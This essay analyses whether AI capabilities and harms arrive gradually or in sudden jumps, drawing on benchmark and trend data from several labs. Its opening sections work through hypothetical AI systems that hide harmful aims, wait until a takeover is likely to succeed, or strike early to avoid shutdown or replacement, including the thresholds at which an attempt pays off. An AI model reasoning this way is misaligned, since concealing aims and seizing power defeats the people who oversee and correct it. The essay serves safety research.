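The treacherous turn that Barnett described can follow from a simple calculation. Let p be an AI system's chance of success if it tries to seize power, V the value it places on succeeding, F the value it places on failing (after which people would probably shut it down), and B the value of the best thing it can get by cooperating. If the system maximises expected value, it makes the attempt when

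pV + (1 − p)F > B, or p > (B − F)/(V − F)

With V = 100, F = 0 and B = 80, an AI system tries to take over only once its chance of success exceeds 80%. In a series of such systems with chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the first four would do no harm and the fifth would try to take over.

Yudkowsky similarly argued in his 2021 debate with Christiano that an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing will wait, whereas one that can conceal everything will strike. The two AIs may be only hours apart in development.

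When a harmful act takes many steps, the jump in harm is much sharper if the system holds back until it is likely to succeed. Suppose a takeover needs 50 steps and the system waits for an 80% chance of success. If its reliability per step rises from 99.4% to 99.6%, its chance of success rises from 74% to 82%, and it goes from doing nothing to attempting the takeover. A test that only counts harmful acts would show no increase before that attempt.

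Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists much the same considerations, along with any inhibitions the system has about lying, hacking or whatever else the plan requires. He notes that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume systems so powerful that they could succeed easily and in many different ways. If success is less certain, a system's decision depends on how bad failure would be for it and how good the alternative is, and people can influence both. But a better alternative only raises the threshold. If B goes from 80 to 95, the system cooperates for longer, but any attempt it does make has at least a 95% chance of succeeding.

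*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns a reward r at each time step and discounts future rewards by 1% per step. If people shut it down with a probability of 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50r to the system, while seizing control is worth 99r minus a one-off loss. Seizing control is therefore the better choice for the system if that loss is below about 49r.

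Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If we suppose instead that it can fail, that failure leads to shutdown, and that trying has no other downside, the attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success passes 51%. If people shut the system down with a probability of 10% per step, that threshold falls to about 9%. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon therefore has a reason to try even while it is likely to fail. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues, without the formula, that a system may never get its chance if it waits, because further training might change its aims or the developer might abandon it for a newer model.

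Barnett replied that some system would try too early and fail. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical AI systems, all secretly planning an attack. They need ten years to prepare, but each estimates the time for itself, with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, when it is nowhere near ready. With ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years and is still almost always premature. With only three, there is a decent chance that the first attacker is ready.

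This is a good reply if the systems make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably share the same misjudgement, so they might behave more like one system than a thousand. titotal counts successive versions as separate systems, which seems fair if developers retrain them substantially, but less fair if each version changes little from the last.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that AI systems could keep holding back across several generations. An early system would have to acquire hidden aims, identify with its successors enough to wait for them, and hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects the tendency to act covertly to change continuously between generations, so developers can observe it early. One commenter replied that systems might learn to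 hide reliably long before they could take over. Developers could then study only the weaker systems that hide badly, and what they learned might not apply to systems that hide well.

### New access

Access can change overnight, as when the shop owner connected the main account. It can also grow in less obvious ways, such as when a model is allowed to run longer. *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks, raised Claude Opus 4.6's limit from 100 actions per task to 200. The share of hard tasks it completed perfectly rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, although the model was the same.

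AISI found something similar with its simulated attack. Models got further when they could process more tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. For some other tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it says this limit understates what the models can do. A customer who uses more tokens than the evaluators did may therefore have a more dangerous system than the one they measured, even if nobody has retrained it.

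Access also includes the number of copies. Once a developer has trained a system, it can run thousands of copies with little extra effort, and some people expect this to cause a jump. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this easily. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. It is therefore hard to see how copying could create a jump, though it can amplify one.

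This reply holds only if the old system had the same permissions as the new one. If earlier assistants could only read a company's invoices, and a thousand copies of the new one can pay them, the company goes from having no assistants that can pay invoices to having a thousand, rather than replacing ones that were slightly worse at it.

The best objection to treating access as a source of jumps is that people choose when to grant it and can grant it in small amounts. When *Odysseys* varied the limit on actions, Opus 4.6 completed 50.5% of the hard tasks with 120 actions, 59.5% with 150 and 67% with 180. A cautious operator could raise the limit by 20 actions at a time, check the results and lower it again if something went wrong, which isn't possible with a discovery that has already leaked.

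But the people who grant access are often not the people who tested the system. A developer may test a model carefully before releasing it, and thousands of customers then decide separately what to connect it to.

A sufficiently capable system may also get access that nobody granted. Carlsmith compares AI systems to Bob, a contractor whose employer pays him but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account. This arrangement works only while Bob can't hack the account. If Bob gradually gets better at hacking, the employer may lose control of the money on a particular day without having made any decision.

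### New methods and missing components

Developers sometimes change how they train their systems, and a new method can greatly improve an ability in one development step. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model trained to reason before it answers, managed more than 100 steps.

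Other methods bring smaller gains. In *h1*, training the model on chains of up to three mathematics problems raised its success on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, and adding four-problem chains to the training raised its success on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.2%. Both success rates more than doubled, but they stayed low enough to leave plenty of room for intermediate systems.

Yudkowsky worries about a more extreme case, in which adding one component takes an AI system from being able to do little to being able to do nearly everything. One of his examples is the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each fission sets off a certain number of others. If that number averages 0.99, one fission leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If it averages 1.01, the reaction can keep growing. Yudkowsky grants that there was an almost self-sustaining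 pile an hour earlier, but it produced hardly any power. Likewise, an AI system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as good as one with all of them.

In the nuclear case, physicists knew from theory which number to watch. Nobody has such a theory for general intelligence, or knows whether there is a critical number. AI Impacts accepts that a simple and valuable idea could bring a sudden advance, but points out that people have discovered many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare. To expect one here, we would need a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other simple inventions.

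The best-known argument is an analogy with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards and have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. In Yudkowsky's words, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but not 10% of the environmental impact. If a small change to an ape's brain could increase its impact that much, a small change to an AI system might have a similar effect.

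AI Impacts answers that evolution was optimising for the ability to survive and prosper in the short term, not for the things humans are good at. It isn't clear that humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids on that measure. A designer aiming for human-like success could probably have made a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was only somewhat worse than a human. AI Impacts also suspects that humans owe much of their success to what groups can do with innovations such as language, rather than to much greater individual intelligence.

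Christiano makes essentially the same reply, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the "changing selection pressures argument". Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for the abilities that later made humans so powerful, so those abilities stayed low until the pressures changed. AI developers are always trying to make useful systems. Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but most companies don't leave such an obvious improvement until last. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution.

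Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, adding a few genes to an ape produced a creature that could master a huge range of new subjects. He concludes that small changes can greatly increase ability, and that AI developers might come across one that does. He grants that systems trained like GPT-3 follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes probably did make chimpanzee-like animals much better at accumulating culture. The disagreement is then over whether human researchers would overlook the equivalent changes to AI systems. Thousands of people are looking for such changes and large profits are available, so fewer should be left to find late. This makes a large jump from a missing component less likely than the evolutionary story suggests, but it doesn't rule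 one out, because researchers can't try a change that nobody has thought of.

The missing component can also be a skill needed for a particular harmful task, rather than a part of general intelligence. AI Impacts discusses the idea that an AI system can replace a human only when it is good enough at every part of the job, by which time it will be far better than humans at some parts. A system that could do everything in a fraud except make a convincing phone call would then become dangerous as soon as it could make one. AI Impacts replies that people can usually work alongside a new technology before it replaces them. A criminal could make the phone calls while the AI did the rest of the fraud. Misuse by people would therefore tend to appear before AI systems could do the same harm on their own, and harmfulness would rise more gradually.

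### AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, a feedback loop that Yudkowsky compared to reinvestment. This loop can make progress abrupt from month to month even when progress per unit of research stays smooth.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and we measure progress by how often their research speed doubles. Each doubling takes b times as much research as the last, where b is more than 1. But the systems now work twice as fast, so it takes b/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take the following times.

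| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling (b) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7.2 months | 4.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

With b = 1.2, the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh doublings together take less than six months. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into 30 months, which can't happen in reality, so some limit must apply before then. With b = 3, the loop slows down.

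In this model, b = 2 is the exact law of diminishing returns that Yudkowsky considered so improbable. But the pace can stay manageable for a long time even if b isn't exactly 2. With b = 1.9, the tenth doubling still takes more than seven months. The pace depends on how far b is from 2 and whether b changes as the systems improve.

The model also leaves out anything that better researchers can't speed up. If every doubling needs a three-month training run, no doubling can take less than three months. Progress would then settle into fast but steady exponential growth.

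AI Impacts objects more broadly that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It would change its mind if quantitative models of this particular loop suggested very fast growth. That is a reasonable demand, but the table shows that it is hard to satisfy, because a modest error in estimating b can change a model's prediction from a slowdown to an explosion.

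As the loop makes doublings faster, a developer that releases a system every six months would fit more of them into each release. The developer could instead stop and test the system after every doubling, even when doublings take only a few weeks, so the loop does not by itself make any development step larger.

Outsiders might not see the intermediate systems. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in the debate, a company uses an AI system internally to help build other systems. It then applies the system to itself, gives the result ten times the computing power and decides not to tell an outside contact. The public would then be like the people in the hypothetical history who saw only systems A, B and F.

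### Real jumps and apparent ones

The five mechanisms produce different kinds of change, and smaller development steps do not help equally with all of them.

| Mechanism | Kind of change | Would smaller steps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step tasks | Mostly the appearance of a jump, to people who count only completed tasks | Yes |
| Strategic restraint | A real jump in the harm one system does; more gradual across many different systems | Only if some systems try too early |
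| New access | A real jump, if people grant it all at once | Yes |
| A missing component | A real jump, if such a component exists | Not if the component works all at once |
| Recursive self-improvement | A steep curve per month; the appearance of a jump to outsiders | Yes, but they don't create more time |

A new training method can produce anything from a steep curve to a real jump, depending on whether partly applying it gives part of the benefit. DeepSeek's move from V3 to R1 looks like a jump if we compare only those two models, but it would look like a steep curve if successive versions from partway through R1's training could complete 10, 30 and then 60 steps of a task.

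New access is the least speculative of the mechanisms that can produce a real jump, since people connect AI systems to new tools and accounts every day. It is also the easiest to break into smaller steps. The case for a missing component rests largely on one evolutionary example that both sides can explain. Strategic restraint is harder to dismiss, because a system with no harmful aims would behave well, and so would one that is waiting to act on such aims. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to find out what a system would do if it expected to succeed, and they can't learn that by making tests easier to pass or repeating them more often.

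## Have AI capabilities advanced smoothly so far?

If new training methods or the addition of missing components often cause jumps in capability, the records of past AI systems should contain some. Those records measure capability, not propensity or access, so they are evidence about only one part of harmfulness.

### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts studied 37 trends in the history of technology, including the size of ships, the span of bridges and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. Ten events each advanced at least one measure by more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and another 53 produced jumps that were smaller or less certain. The George Washington Bridge, for example, opened in 1931 with a main span nearly twice as long as any before it.

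The number of sudden jumps depends on what one measures. The first nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. An air force that cared about how much one aircraft could destroy therefore faced an enormous discontinuity, even though the cost of explosive power may not have changed abruptly.

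A smooth trend can also produce a jump in something that depends on it. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, cut the fastest crossing from days to about 16 hours. Aircraft were already faster than ships, and their range had been growing for years, but this didn't affect crossing times until their range exceeded the width of the ocean.

About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of more than 100 years. That share is too high to use as the odds of such a jump in AI, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained jumps. Averaged over the trends' whole history, each trend had such a jump about once per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade.

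Years of earlier progress are also a poor unit for measuring jumps in a technology that moves as fast as AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon has doubled about every four months. At that pace, ten years of progress would be 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A jump worth one year would look very small in the AI Impacts survey, yet it would take a model from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. The rarity of jumps worth a century of progress in other technologies is therefore only weak evidence against the much smaller jumps that would matter in AI.

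### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on the assumption that progress will be smooth relative to compute and research effort, though not necessarily relative to time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this "approximate continuity".

DeepMind's example of a jump it assumes will not happen is a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. It thinks safety researchers would very probably fail to foresee some major problem with such a system. If approximate continuity holds, researchers can test their methods on each system and find the flawed assumptions as capabilities improve. They can also plan for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave stronger ones for later.

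This assumption is weaker than it may sound. It concerns general capabilities, so a model could still go from useless to expert at a specific task, such as forging invoices, in one step. It also rules out only large jumps, and DeepMind's example is about as large as a jump could be.

Scaling laws are probably the best evidence for the assumption. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth power law as training compute grows by a factor of more than ten million. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11%. Christiano's argument that somebody will build a slightly worse version first also supports the assumption, as does the survey of past technologies, though perhaps only weakly. But a scaling law describes an average over many predictions, and an average can fall smoothly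 while particular abilities appear suddenly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition stayed close to zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then rose sharply.

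Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

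Suppose four successive models add numbers whose sums have four digits, and get each digit right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The average number of correct digits rises steadily, from 1.2 to 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6. If a tester counts only perfect answers, the scores are 0.8%, 6%, 24% and 66%, because every digit must be right. A 50-step attack seems to become possible suddenly for the same reason, since every step must succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing suitable scoring rules.

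Later work found that scoring explains much of the effect but not all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with a continuous score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training smaller models further on a task could help predict when larger models would become able to do it. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much training compute.

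A factor of four is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, slightly more than one of the half-order-of-magnitude steps in the worked example. That would be enough to anticipate the next system if developers take steps of that size, but not if they increase compute a hundredfold at once.

Schaeffer's argument is also less reassuring about harm than about addition. A tester can give partial credit for a sum that is almost right, but a bank's login page rejects a password with one wrong character. If the harm depends on getting every character right, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and the smoother score is useful mainly for anticipating the harm.

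### The arrival of reasoning models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

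Looking at one company's models makes it easier to judge whether this was a jump or a trend break. These are Epoch AI's scores for some of OpenAI's leading releases.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
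| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the score rose by about 4.5 points a year. It then rose 14 points in seven months, as OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, and another 10 points over the following year. The series therefore looks like a modest jump followed by growth about twice as fast as before.

At the earlier pace, a 14-point gain would have taken about three years, well short of ten. o1-preview scored roughly halfway through that gain, so there was an intermediate system to study. The true gap may also be several points larger or smaller, because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4o runs from 118 to 131.

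### OpenAI's log-perplexity record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a different kind of record, partly as a basis for shared limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, the way to understand the pace of AI is to track how well successive models predict.

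The measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns some probability to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every word in the test. In practice, models work with tokens, which may be parts of words. A lower score means better prediction. A score of 0.904, about what GPT-4o achieved on OpenAI's test, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40%.

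OpenAI published scores for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. The score, where lower is better, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave a 40% probability to what came next in the code, a year at the old rate would raise that to about 41%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to about 47%. Nine months at the new rate lower the score by more than the previous four years did.

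Du and colleagues argue that some abilities appear when prediction error crosses a threshold. If they are right and the thresholds are evenly spaced, models would now pass them about seven times as often. Abilities could then seem to arrive in clusters even though prediction was improving without a jump.

One explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) replied to METR that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then did a few larger training runs with computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw calls this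 the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

The published scores partly support this. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a log-perplexity of about 0.876. OpenAI released o3 two months later with a worse score, about 0.902. The old slope therefore reflects both how well OpenAI could train models and which ones it chose to build on.

However, two lost years of progress at the old rate amount to only 0.044, which the new rate would recover in less than four months. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest public model in the series. So either OpenAI missed much more progress than the old slope suggests, or the larger training runs account for the rest of the acceleration. Both are possible. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help settle this. If the scores tracked compute,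 the break would reflect higher spending rather than a change in what each unit of compute can do.

Log-perplexity also misses a large part of progress because it measures a model only after pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve in reply to Pachocki. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that the score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives examples. GPT-4o and o1 both had a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest log-perplexity of the models listed but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

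OpenAI's record therefore shows almost nothing in late 2024, when its models' measured capability rose fastest. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much such a record leaves out. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at their frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models are similar, a large share of progress could continue without any change in log-perplexity.

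### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research there. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI scores gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true ratio was nearer 1.3 or 3.

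Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

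Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate for a jump in the public record. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. At the earlier pace, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its previous models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

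The slope of the new trend depends heavily on where the trend is taken to start. When Anthropic placed the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. When it placed the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The second slope is so steep because it is based on little more than the jump to Mythos Preview.

A single larger model could explain the step. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend line. One would expect this if Anthropic had gained a few months' progress by building a bigger model and everything else had continued as before.

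Later models make it unlikely that a single jump at Mythos is the full explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models could fit a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after. But the internal models in METR's graph continue to rise faster than the old trend. A jump may still be part of the explanation, because dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

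### AI assistance or reasoning training?

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. If METR is right, the feedback loop of AI improving AI has begun to appear in the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute.

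Anthropic, however, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people responsible. In an informal survey with 130 responses, its technical staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast. Computing power also limits research, since people have to test promising ideas in large, expensive experiments.

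How much AI assistance can explain therefore depends on how much faster progress becomes when staff are more productive. Suppose that when staff become u times as productive, progress becomes u^a times as fast. Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain and thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or around fortyfold. This implies that a is about 0.19, so the fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the same gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies that a is about 0.40. On his estimate, a sixfold productivity gain would be enough to double the pace.

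Anthropic's view seems to have shifted over the following months. In a public report in August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

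The most interesting alternative comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who thinks Anthropic may be having the same acceleration that OpenAI had in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, observes that the industry-wide acceleration that year was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate in this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled too. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original speed. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough then. Large-scale reasoning training could have caused both accelerations, with Anthropic adopting it later.

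This shows that a company's progress can double in speed with little help from AI, so the doubling at Anthropic is not in itself evidence of a feedback loop. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was almost exactly on the old trend. It was released in February 2025 with an AECI score of 140, up from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months earlier, which is about 15 points a year. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have expanded its reasoning training much later in 2025. METR is also confident that compute growth doesn't explain the doubling, which counts against nostalgebraist's explanation if METR included the compute that Anthropic used for reasoning training.

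Reasoning training can't directly explain OpenAI's 2026 break either, because log-perplexity measures models before that stage. Anyone who doubts that AI assistance contributed to the breaks therefore needs one explanation for OpenAI, such as gw's, and another for Anthropic. Needing two explanations is not a serious weakness, since the breaks appeared in different measures at different companies, a few months apart. But AI assistance could partly explain both, and METR saw evidence for it that the sceptics haven't seen.

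The next few models should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic got a one-off gain from reasoning training, its slope would stay at its new level. If OpenAI's progress came from a backlog, its curve would flatten again once the backlog ran out. If AI is speeding up AI research, both curves should keep getting steeper, unless further improvements become harder to find at a matching rate.

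### Measurements that can create or hide a break

The acceleration may also come partly from the measurements. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the later rise would be a correction rather than faster progress.

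An index built from benchmark scores has no natural unit, which makes it hard to compare rates of progress at different times. Suppose five systems, released a year apart, score 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. The yearly gains seem to double after the third system. If the designers of the index had counted every 20 points above 120 as 10, the same systems would score 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and the gains would be constant. Both versions rank the systems in the same order. We can conclude that the pace of progress doubled only if we assume that a point at the top of the original scale represents as much ability as a point lower down.

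Log-perplexity is better in this respect because its scale comes from probabilities rather than from a selection of test questions. But OpenAI measured it only on code, so a developer could lower its model's score by adding more code to the training data, without improving the model as much at anything else. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that developers can also shift the score by changing how they arrange training or format the test. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are not directly comparable because each company uses its own code, but their slopes are comparable.

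Time horizons use a unit that everyone understands, but evaluators are running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's tests contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it. The best models could also do almost everything in the tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which at four months per doubling is more than a year of progress. With data this imprecise, evaluators could easily miss a jump worth six months of progress or mistake random error for one.

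Even so, the estimate was enough to convince Cotra by early March that a forecast from January 2026 was much too conservative. Cotra had expected the best time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. At the time of the forecast, Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on models' ability to do AI research. METR's November update aimed to extend the range of tasks, and Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended ones. The open-ended tasks create a new difficulty because no program can automatically check whether somebody has chosen a good research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff had to judge the results themselves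 and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

When a test becomes too easy, scores level off, and switching to a harder one can make the next model look like a leap. The measured pace also depends on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google found when they used AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

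This suggests that ability at well-specified tasks can rise steeply while ability at other work rises more slowly. The benchmarks may still be accurate for the tasks they contain, but real research is messier, and success is harder to define. Which rate of progress matters for safety depends on the harm. Finding a flaw in software resembles a benchmark task, because an attacker can check at once whether the attack works. Running a long fraud against people who may become suspicious probably resembles one less.

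### Jumps or trend breaks?

AI capabilities plotted against calendar time have mostly shown trend breaks since 2024. OpenAI's slope on the Epoch index roughly doubled with reasoning models, Anthropic's slope on its own index roughly doubled after October 2025, and OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026. There may also be small jumps on top of these breaks. The step from GPT-4o to o1 equaled about three years of progress at OpenAI's slow earlier pace, and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend. Neither jump is close to the ten-year threshold, but both were large enough to matter to anyone responsible for testing the next model.

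It is less clear whether progress has been smooth when it is plotted against compute. METR's finding that compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration suggests that each unit of training compute now brings more progress than before, which would be a trend break on that axis too. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same is true there without the company's compute figures. If AI systems are finding better algorithms, progress could still follow a straight line when plotted against effective compute, but the public data can't show whether it does.

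The evidence so far is therefore consistent with DeepMind's assumption, but partly because the assumption would be hard to refute. It allows any speed-up that comes from more research effort, which presumably includes work by AI systems, so almost any acceleration could be attributed to rising inputs after the fact. A counterexample would be a large jump in general capability while compute and research, including research by AI, stayed roughly constant. Nothing in the public record looks like that. The step to o1 is perhaps the closest, since it came with no improvement in log-perplexity, but it followed the introduction of a new kind of training, and OpenAI released an intermediate version first.

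A trend break can still change the size of each development step. Models released six months apart would differ by about 8 points at Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year, but by about 14 at 28.8 points a year. To return to the old step size, Anthropic would have to build models about every three months, which would give its evaluators about half as long to study each one.

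## Has harmful behaviour appeared gradually or suddenly?

More capable models are not necessarily more inclined to do harm, so we can't tell from records of capability how harmful behaviour has grown. Harmful behaviour can change during a single model's training, from one model to the next, or once people start using a model. A change can be sudden on one of these timescales and gradual on another.

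### Narrow training with broad effects

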